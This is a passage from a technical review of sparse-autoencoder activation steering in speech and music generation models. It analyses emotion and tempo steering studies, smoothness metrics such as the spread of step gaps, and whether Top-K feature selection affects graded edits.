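This happens after Top-K, so a feature that Top-K set to zero gets an activation of exactly α. In their formula, the decoded vector replaces the original one, which discards the reconstruction error. For a given activation vector, that error is the same at every α, so discarding it can't create a threshold.

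The steering strengths tested ranged from −60 to +60. With a single feature, the speech's similarity to recordings of the target emotion rose smoothly from about 0.77 to 0.86. Across 20 neutral utterances, negative strengths generally lowered the spectral centroid and positive strengths raised it. The spectral centroid is the average frequency of the sound weighted by its magnitude, which listeners hear as brightness. In a separate test at one strength, a feature raised the average pitch from 168 to 191 Hz without significantly changing the length of the utterance.

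The shape of the response depended on the emotion and on the number of features. One feature was enough for a steady increase in happiness, but anger and sadness responded better to three or six. In a second speech model, LLaSA, similarity to anger stayed close to the neutral level at low strengths, rose above it at a strength of around 2 and continued to climb. The selection rule is unlikely to have caused the nearly flat response at low strengths if the strength was also added after selection in LLaSA.

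The similarity score may be a poor guide to what people hear. For anger, steering with six random features scored 0.892, almost as high as the 0.912 for the selected features. But when 20 listeners rated how accurately the speech expressed the target emotions, random features averaged 1.82 out of 5 and selected ones 3.22. A smooth rise in the score therefore might not sound like a smooth rise in emotion. The ratings don't test this directly, because the listeners compared steering methods rather than successive steering strengths.

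At high strength, Du and colleagues compared their method with adding a difference of means, and used speech recognition to count mistakes in the spoken words:

| Measure under strong steering | Selected SAE features | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| Average word error rate | 0.57% | 2.86% |
| Average share of words deleted | 0% | 2.05% |
| Largest share of words deleted | 0% | 14.89% |

This suggests that the SAE edit has a wider usable range, but Du and colleagues don't state the strength or length of either edit, so the difference of means may have done more damage because it moved the activations further. At ordinary strengths, the SAE edit produced fewer word errors in three of six comparisons and more in the other three.

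### Tempo, mood and instruments

The most detailed strength sweep is in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026), in which Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues steered Ace-Step, a model that generates music from text. They first looked for the layers that control musical concepts. They generated a track from one prompt but gave a single layer the text information from a second prompt, such as one that asked for a male voice instead of a female one. Two of the 24 layers that bring text into the music had most of the influence.

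They trained SAEs on the outputs of those layers and selected features strongly active for a concept and weakly active for its opposite. They summed those features' decoder directions to get a steering vector $v$, then added $\alpha v$ to the layer's output. They describe the SAEs as TopK but also cite the paper that introduced BatchTopK. The distinction doesn't affect the edit, because neither rule acts on $\alpha$.

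For nine concepts, including tempo, mood and piano, they generated 100 tracks at each of 15 positive and 15 negative strengths. Two audio models, MuQ and CLAP, scored how well each track matched a description such as "a fast track". To measure smoothness, Staniszewski and colleagues rescaled the change in score to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the gaps between neighbouring strengths:

$$g_i = A_{i+1} - A_i, \qquad S = \mathrm{std}(g_i)$$

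$A_i$ is the rescaled change at the $i$-th strength, and a lower $S$ means more even steps. The results include:

| Method | S from MuQ | S from CLAP |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, two layers | 0.057 | 0.055 |
| Difference of means, two layers | 0.063 | 0.052 |
| Difference of means, all layers | 0.092 | 0.071 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.056 | 0.045 |
| Switching to a concept prompt partway through generation | 0.185 | 0.223 |

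With 15 steps in one direction, a perfectly even response would score 0, and a single jump from no effect to full effect would score about 0.25. The SAE's score was much closer to that of the even response. But a response that rose evenly over nine steps and stayed flat over the other six would score 0.054, slightly better than the SAE. $S$ doesn't depend on the order of the gaps, so it can't be used to tell whether flat stretches come at the start, in the middle or at the end.

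Steering with a difference of means was about as smooth as steering with the SAE when applied to the same two layers, although it uses neither features nor a selection rule. The smoothness therefore probably comes from adding a fixed vector at suitable layers. The SAE did slightly better at introducing the concept while preserving the rest of the track, but the gap was smaller than the reported uncertainty.

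Staniszewski and colleagues also checked the audio models' scores against direct measurements of the SAE-steered tracks, comparing tempo scores with the number of sound onsets per second and mood scores with the spectral centroid. The correlations were all above 0.98, which shows that the sound itself changed over the range of strengths, not just the audio models' scores. They don't establish that the steps were even, because any two curves that rise steadily will correlate strongly.

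The 32 people who listened to tracks for three of the concepts heard only small differences in smoothness between the methods. The large gap in the table between steering and prompt switching may therefore matter less to listeners than it appears to.

Staniszewski and colleagues capped each method's strength at the point where the track had changed about as much as it would under a different prompt, so their sweep doesn't show where the usable range ends. Up to that cap, the production quality of SAE-steered tracks stayed within 0.07 points of the unsteered score of 7.40 on a 1-to-10 scale. They expect quality to fall more noticeably well beyond the cap.

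They suppress a concept by reversing the sign of $v$. For example, they subtract the female-voice vector to steer towards a male voice, and subtracting the tempo vector slows the music. As in Kaneko and colleagues' sentiment test, steering in both directions works without a signed code.

### Whether the edits test Top-K

None of the four studies puts the steering strength through the selection rule:

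| Study | Where Top-K acts during steering | What the strength changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | On the attribute text | The size of the finished code |
| Kim and Ghadiyaram | Nowhere | The size of the concept's code |
| Du and colleagues | On each token, before the edit | Activations after selection |
| Staniszewski and colleagues | Nowhere | The size of a fixed vector |

The smooth results are evidence against the broad claim that features learned with Top-K can only be switched on or off. They don't test the narrower claim that an edit made before selection meets a dead zone and a jump, because none of the edits had to cross a selection boundary. None of the four studies trained a matching SAE with another sparsity rule.

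Top-K could still interfere with a slider for faces if the user controlled it through wording instead of λ. "A slight smile", "a smile" and "a big smile" would each go through the encoder separately, and a feature could enter or leave the code between one wording and the next. The same would happen if a researcher blended the embeddings of a neutral text and an attribute text in small steps and encoded each blend:

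$$x_A(s) = (1-s)\,x_{\text{neutral}} + s\,x_{\text{smile}}$$

Comparing how landmarks move as $s$ increases with how they move as λ increases would directly test the selection rule in an existing SAE. With 128 active features, though, each swap might change only a small part of the steering vector, so the smile could appear to widen smoothly even if the code jumped many times.
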